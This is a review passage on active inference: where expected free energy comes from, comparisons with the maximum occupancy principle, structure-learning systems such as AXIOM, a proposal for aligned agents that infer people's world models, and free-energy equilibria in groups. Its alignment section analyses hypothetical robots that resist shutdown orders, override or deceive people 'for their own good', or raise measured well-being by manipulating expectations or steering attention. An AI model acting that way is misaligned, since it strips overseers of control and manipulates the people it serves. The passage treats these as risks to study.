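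The theorems show that active inference can match reward maximisation, but not that it explains choice better. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore both at random and in search of information, and like to keep their options open. They add that exploration often increases reward in the long run, so this behaviour does not rule out reward as the goal. They propose deciding between the two accounts by comparing how well each fits people's choices.

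### Where does expected free energy come from?

Exploration would be a stronger argument for active inference if it followed from minimising variational free energy, which the theory uses to explain perception and learning. The formula for expected free energy looks similar, and Da Costa's thesis sets the two side by side, with complexity becoming risk and accuracy becoming ambiguity. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the resemblance is misleading.

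They extended variational free energy to future observations in what they considered the most natural way, and the result discouraged exploration. Variational free energy penalises complexity, so an agent that minimises it for future observations tends to avoid those that would change its beliefs. Expected free energy equals this extended quantity minus the expected information gain, and they attribute the drive to explore to that subtraction.

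Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), adds that a free energy of the future should bound the log evidence for future observations, and that expected free energy does not meet the conditions for one. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) notes that without a link between the two quantities, nobody can claim that an agent minimising one also minimises the other.

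Researchers also disagree about which formula to start from. Champion, Bowman and colleagues compared four common versions in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. Risk over states plus ambiguity has a published justification, but they could derive only one other version from it. They could derive all four from risk over observations plus ambiguity, but nobody has justified that formula from first principles.

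The second starting point also limits what an agent can prefer if the modeller wants preferences over states too. Suppose each of two states produces its own typical observation 60% of the time and the other state's 40% of the time. No mixture of the states produces either observation more than 60% of the time, so a preference of 0.8 for one observation has no matching preference over states. Solving the equations gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Champion and colleagues stress that working agents can still use either kind of preference, as long as the modeller does not assume that the two are interchangeable.

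One reply relies on physics. Friston and colleagues derive expected free energy from paths of least action, for systems with negligible random fluctuations. In such systems its different versions agree, but the ambiguity term disappears, as it does for precise agents. Friston and colleagues concede, in a passage quoted by Champion and colleagues, that the term is "clearly" redundant as a description of these systems. They keep it in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. This is a reasonable design choice, but the derivation does not require it.

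Nuijten and colleagues offer a different reply by adding "epistemic priors" to the generative model. These priors raise the probability of plans that keep options open and lead to informative observations. Minimising variational free energy under this enlarged model then minimises expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) gets a similar result by adding a constraint on information to another form of free energy. Both approaches let one inference procedure handle perception and planning, which is useful in practice. But in both, the modeller adds the drive for information, so they support Millidge and colleagues' point that free energy minimisation alone does not produce it.

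### An agent without preferences

Other theories also explain exploration without reward. Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent has no preferences and tries to keep its future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. It avoids death because a dead agent has no more choices. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared such an agent with an active inference agent that used a form of sophisticated inference.

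Both agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. They lost energy at every step and had to visit a source to find out whether it had food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave the active inference agent a strong preference against running out of energy and equal preferences for all other states.

The active inference agent settled beside one food source when it chose almost deterministically. There it could eat and learn whether there was food, so risk and ambiguity were both low. More random choices made it explore more widely but die sooner. At a setting where the active inference and maximum occupancy agents had similar lifespans and similarly random choices, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

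A term that rewards informative observations therefore does not guarantee wide exploration. In this grid, the only uncertainty was about the food, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more where uncertainty is widespread. Moreno-Bote also helped develop the maximum occupancy principle. The test used one simple environment. It compared the agents only with each other, so it does not show which behaves more like an animal.

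## What does the theory offer for aligned AI and for groups of agents?

In all the experiments described so far, a modeller gave the agent its preferences. An AI system that works for people would have to act on their preferences, which nobody can write down in full. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) that the system should learn them. In active inference, an agent's world model includes its preferences, so an AI that could infer a person's world model would also learn what that person wants. The paper, revised in 2025, is a research plan and reports no new experiments. The plan starts with structure learning because a person's world model may have a quite different structure from the AI's.

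### Learning a world model

A world model has three parts in this account: states (s), parameters (θ) and structure (m). In the heater example, the state is whether the heater is on, and one parameter is the 0.8 chance of a cool reading when it is off. The structure is the assumption that there is one heater and that it affects the reading. An agent that is unsure of all three can still minimise free energy, which now contains a separate error for each:

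F = D_KL[Q(m) ‖ P(m|d)] + E[D_KL[Q(θ|m) ‖ P(θ|m, d)]] + E[D_KL[Q(s|m, θ) ‖ P(s|m, θ, d)]] − ln P(d)

Here d is the data so far. The agent would update its beliefs about states after every observation, about parameters after a small batch of observations, and about structure after a larger batch, because a causal link takes more data to establish than a state does.

The main difficulty is the number of possible structures. Three variables can form 25 different causal networks without loops, and ten can form about 4 × 10¹⁸. Da Costa and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow the search. One is model reduction, the shortcut described earlier for scoring a simpler model without fitting it from scratch. They advise waiting until the agent has collected enough data, because reducing the model too early can lead to overfitting.

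Another approach is to build in core knowledge, meaning facts that hold in any world the agent might be born into. Developmental psychologists credit human infants with at least seven systems of such knowledge, covering objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other minds. If an infant knows that objects can't affect each other at a distance but agents can, and it sees two things interact across a room, it may conclude that at least one of them is an agent. Without that knowledge, it would have to learn the distinction from data.

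Many structures are also duplicates. If a model has ten interchangeable hidden variables, there are 3,628,800 ways to number them, all expressing the same information. A search that ignores this wastes computation and can give large models too much prior probability. One goal is a measure of distance between models that treats duplicates as identical, but the usual measures give infinity for any two models with different variables. The paper leaves this problem open.

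They recommend building the models by stacking POMDPs, which handle abstract events, and switching linear systems, which handle continuous motion. A pool ball, for instance, follows one simple equation while it rolls and another when it hits a cushion, and the model only has to learn when to switch.

### What researchers have built

In *Supervised structure learning* (2023), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues present an algorithm that grows a model one observation at a time. It compares the current model with versions that add a hidden state, a pattern of movement or a hidden factor, and keeps the most probable. It favours models whose hidden states are informative about observations. They apply it to handwritten digits, simple moving shapes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The supervision consists partly of presenting the data in order, since no agent can learn how things move from shuffled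 frames.

In *From pixels to planning* (2024), Friston, Heins, Da Costa and colleagues built models in layers. Each layer groups neighbouring pixels or moments and passes a summary to the layer above. For the MNIST set of handwritten digits, they built the structure from 13 examples of each digit, then showed the model 10,000 training images once each, of which it used about a fifth. It classified 95.1% of 1,000 new images correctly. Ordinary neural networks exceed 99% on MNIST, though usually with more training data. The evidence the model assigned to an image was a good guide to whether it could classify that image correctly. Its accuracy was 99.8% on the half with the most evidence, which implies about 90% on the other half.

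The same method learned a simplified version of the video game Pong. From 21,280 frames of random play, the researchers selected 1,024 in which the paddle went from one hit to the next without a miss. Learning the structure took about 18 seconds on a personal computer, and the agent then played without missing. Its model contained only successful play, so the agent predicted success and acted to fulfill that prediction. In a slightly harder game based on Breakout, the agent occasionally missed and recovered.

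This approach works only if random play sometimes succeeds. In a game that required twenty correct moves in a row, with three options each time, random play would reach the reward about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Friston and colleagues declined to benchmark their method against others, saying their aim was to maximise model evidence.

*Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Da Costa as last author, translates the code into Python and reproduces three demonstrations. Zaghw and colleagues found that the original program departs from the published equations in several places. For example, it takes the logarithm of an average probability where the equations average the logarithms. They say that matching the original code does not validate the method, and they list benchmarking among the next steps.

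The best evidence so far comes from *AXIOM* (2025), by Conor Heins, Toon Van de Maele and others, mostly at VERSES. Da Costa is thanked in the acknowledgements for discussions but is not an author. AXIOM divides the screen into objects and learns a shared library of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing. When nothing in its model explains an event well, it adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries merging components that may be redundant.

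The team tested it on ten simple arcade-style games of their own design, with 10,000 steps of play in each. Its average total reward was higher than that of two leading deep reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, in six games. In Hunt it scored 206, while the other two scored 4 and 6. It tied with the better of the two in two other games and came last in Cross and Drive, although the text of *AXIOM* describes it as better or on par in every game. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

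These results support structured world models more than they do expected free energy. AXIOM chooses actions by expected reward plus information gain, but a version without information gain scored higher on average in eight of the ten games. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, though in the game Cross the average score rose from −68 to −7. The researchers designed the core knowledge about objects by hand, and they say the next task is to learn it from data.

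In *How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics* (2022), Da Costa and his co-authors argued that active inference already performed well in several robotics settings and could help build more capable autonomous robots.

### Alignment as fitting someone else's model

Da Costa and colleagues define an agent's well-being as the log evidence for its world model, ln P(d), and harm as the negative of this. The model describes both how things go and how they ought to go, so someone whose experience matches their model is doing well. An AI is aligned with a person if its behaviour has high evidence under that person's model. Da Costa and colleagues note that a rock at rest can meet this definition without being any help, so they add a category of agents that act on purpose to improve someone's well-being.

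Such an agent first needs "empathy", meaning beliefs about another agent's internal states. It would observe what a person does, assume that the person minimises expected free energy or some other objective, and infer the world model behind the behaviour. Researchers in computational psychiatry already do something similar when they fit models to patients' choices. But behaviour alone may not be enough to distinguish beliefs from preferences. A person who never presses the heater switch may like the cold or may think the switch is broken. The agent would have a reason to ask which is true, because it seeks to reduce uncertainty.

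To show how this could guide action, they turn to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The authors call the laws an illustration, not a practical solution. They express the First Law as the expected free energy of harm H:

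G = D_KL[P(H|a, d) ‖ P(H|d)] + E[−ln P(o|H, d)]

As before, the first term is risk and the second is ambiguity. Here the preferred distribution, P(H|d), favours low harm. The authors say that minimising this quantity makes a robot cautious, because the risk term steers it away from outcomes that are improbable under P(H|d).

A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose harm is either low or high and the robot observes it perfectly, so ambiguity is zero. The table gives the risk, in nats, of three actions, and the robot picks the action with the lowest risk.

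| Preferred probability of low harm | Certain safety | 0.1% chance of high harm | 20% chance of high harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.882 |

With a preference of 0.9, the robot chooses an action with a 20% chance of high harm over certain safety. The preference works as a target, as it did for the heater, so the robot aims for a 10% chance of high harm. Zero and 20% are equally far from that target, but the KL divergence penalises zero more heavily. A preference of 0.999 reverses that choice, but the robot still favours a 0.1% chance of high harm, or any other chance below about 0.27%, over none. Setting the preference to exactly 1 would give infinite risk to every action with any chance of high harm, so a robot with no safe option could not rank small dangers below large ones. Scoring actions by expected harm alone would avoid both problems.

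Ambiguity can make matters worse. Suppose the preference for safety is 0.95, a person in distress always cries out, and a contented person is equally likely to smile or stay silent. On risk alone, where lower is better, certain safety scores 0.051 and a 20% chance of high harm scores 0.140. But a contented person's signal is less predictable, so adding ambiguity raises the scores to 0.744 for the safe action and 0.694 for the dangerous one. The robot then takes the dangerous action, even though it could infer the person's state exactly from any signal.

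### Could an AI raise well-being in the wrong way?

Log evidence depends on a person's expectations as well as on what happens to them. If someone expects with probability 0.9 to hear from a friend each day, but the friend has stopped writing, each silent day contributes ln 0.1, or −2.30, to their well-being. A robot could raise this daily figure to −0.11 either by persuading the friend to write again or by convincing the person to expect silence with probability 0.9.

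Narrowing someone's life can have a similar effect. If a person has ten equally likely kinds of day, each day scores −2.30, but if a robot confines them to one kind until they expect it with probability 0.99, each day scores −0.01. Fixed preferences offer some protection, since persuasion can't make anyone thrive at a body temperature of 20 °C. They don't protect friendships or plans, which people learn to care about. The robot could judge its actions by the person's original model, but then it would count an honest change of mind as harm.

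Comparing people is also difficult. Someone who makes ten independent observations, each with probability 0.9, has a log evidence of −1.05, while someone who makes one has −0.11. By this measure, the more attentive person is worse off, although nothing bad has happened to either. Da Costa and colleagues recognise that estimates of well-being depend on how finely the robot models a person, and suggest using model evidence to choose the level of detail. For groups, they sketch a version that gives everyone the same preferred distribution of harm, and say that the right choice is an ethical and social question outside the paper's scope.

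They expect the other two laws to follow from the First Law. People dislike being disobeyed, so a robot would learn to obey unless obeying caused more harm. It would also learn to protect itself, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. Obedience would then depend on the robot's own estimate of harm. A robot that thought people were better off with it running would have a reason to resist an order to shut down, and the learned version of the Third Law would strengthen that reason.

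The authors acknowledge much of this danger. Empathy alone does not make an agent safe, they say, because an adversary can use a good model of someone to manipulate them. Even a benevolent agent may override explicit orders or deceive people for their own good. They therefore suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand well enough what benefits people. Nobody can yet build the full proposal, because it requires agents that can learn the structure of world models different from their own.

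### Groups of agents

An agent can sometimes be aligned with another without modelling it. Da Costa and his co-authors give the example of gut bacteria, which generally serve their host's interests without any theory of its mind. This suggests studying which interactions are good for every member of a group. Two of Da Costa's collaborators on this question, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jan Kulveit, belong to the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, which studies systems made up of many people and AIs. VERSES researchers, not including Da Costa, published a vision of humans and AI systems sharing intelligence in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022).

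*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak, Da Costa, Kulveit and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that have limited rationality and may have false beliefs. Each agent minimises a free energy that measures how far its beliefs about the future diverge from its preferences, which take the form of a biased probability model. In a free-energy equilibrium, no agent can lower its free energy by changing only its own behaviour. This generalises the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

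An earlier account of bounded rationality, by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, helps to show what this adds. In their theory, an agent has a utility U and a habitual policy π₀, and it chooses the policy π that maximises

E_π[U] − (1/β) D_KL[π ‖ π₀]

They also call this quantity a free energy, though with the opposite sign. The divergence penalizes departures from habit. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) interprets β as a degree of rationality. An agent with β near zero keeps to its habits, while one with a very large β can search for the best policy. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that optimizing this free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who incurs an exponential penalty for reducing the agent's payoffs. The adversary's best strategy leaves the agent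 indifferent among its options, as in a Nash equilibrium. The adversary is only a way of describing a single agent's choice, whereas Hyland and his co-authors model several real agents with different beliefs and degrees of rationality.

A small game using Ortega and Braun's formula shows how rationality affects cooperation. Two players start with 1 point each, and either can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Out of habit, each cooperates half the time. The table compares the equilibrium, where each player considers only their own score, with the policies that are best for the pair.

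| β | Chance of cooperating at equilibrium | Points each | Chance if they optimise jointly | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.54 | 0.88 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

As β grows, the equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody cooperates, so more rational players end up worse off. At β = 1, both players would have a lower free energy under the joint policies (−2.43 instead of −1.43), but either could lower their own further by cooperating less. Da Costa and colleagues describe free-energy equilibria as maximising well-being for each member of a group, but this is true only if everyone else's behaviour stays fixed.

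Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré reached a similar conclusion for active inference agents in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2025). In simulations of repeated games with two and three players, agents that each minimised their own expected free energy did not necessarily minimise the group's total.

Hyland and colleagues use this contrast between equilibrium and joint minimisation to study cooperation. They extend ideas from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested people to good collective results. In the game above, fining a player 2 points for not cooperating would raise the chance of cooperation at β = 1 from 0.27 to 0.73.

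Hyland (2026) extends the theory in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*. He adds a penalty for changing beliefs as well as habits, and uses it to explain curiosity, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning. He also models how someone can influence an agent's choices by directing its attention, without changing its values or beliefs. An AI could therefore steer people without changing their world models. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) also extends the theory, by defining a free energy for the whole system of agents. When this free energy is at its minimum, a coalition's probability rises exponentially with its value.

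Most games have several equilibria, and some are bad for nearly everyone. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that a society could settle into a free-energy equilibrium in which a few agents control the rest to their detriment. It calls for research into what makes some equilibria better than others and how incentives could move a society towards the better ones.
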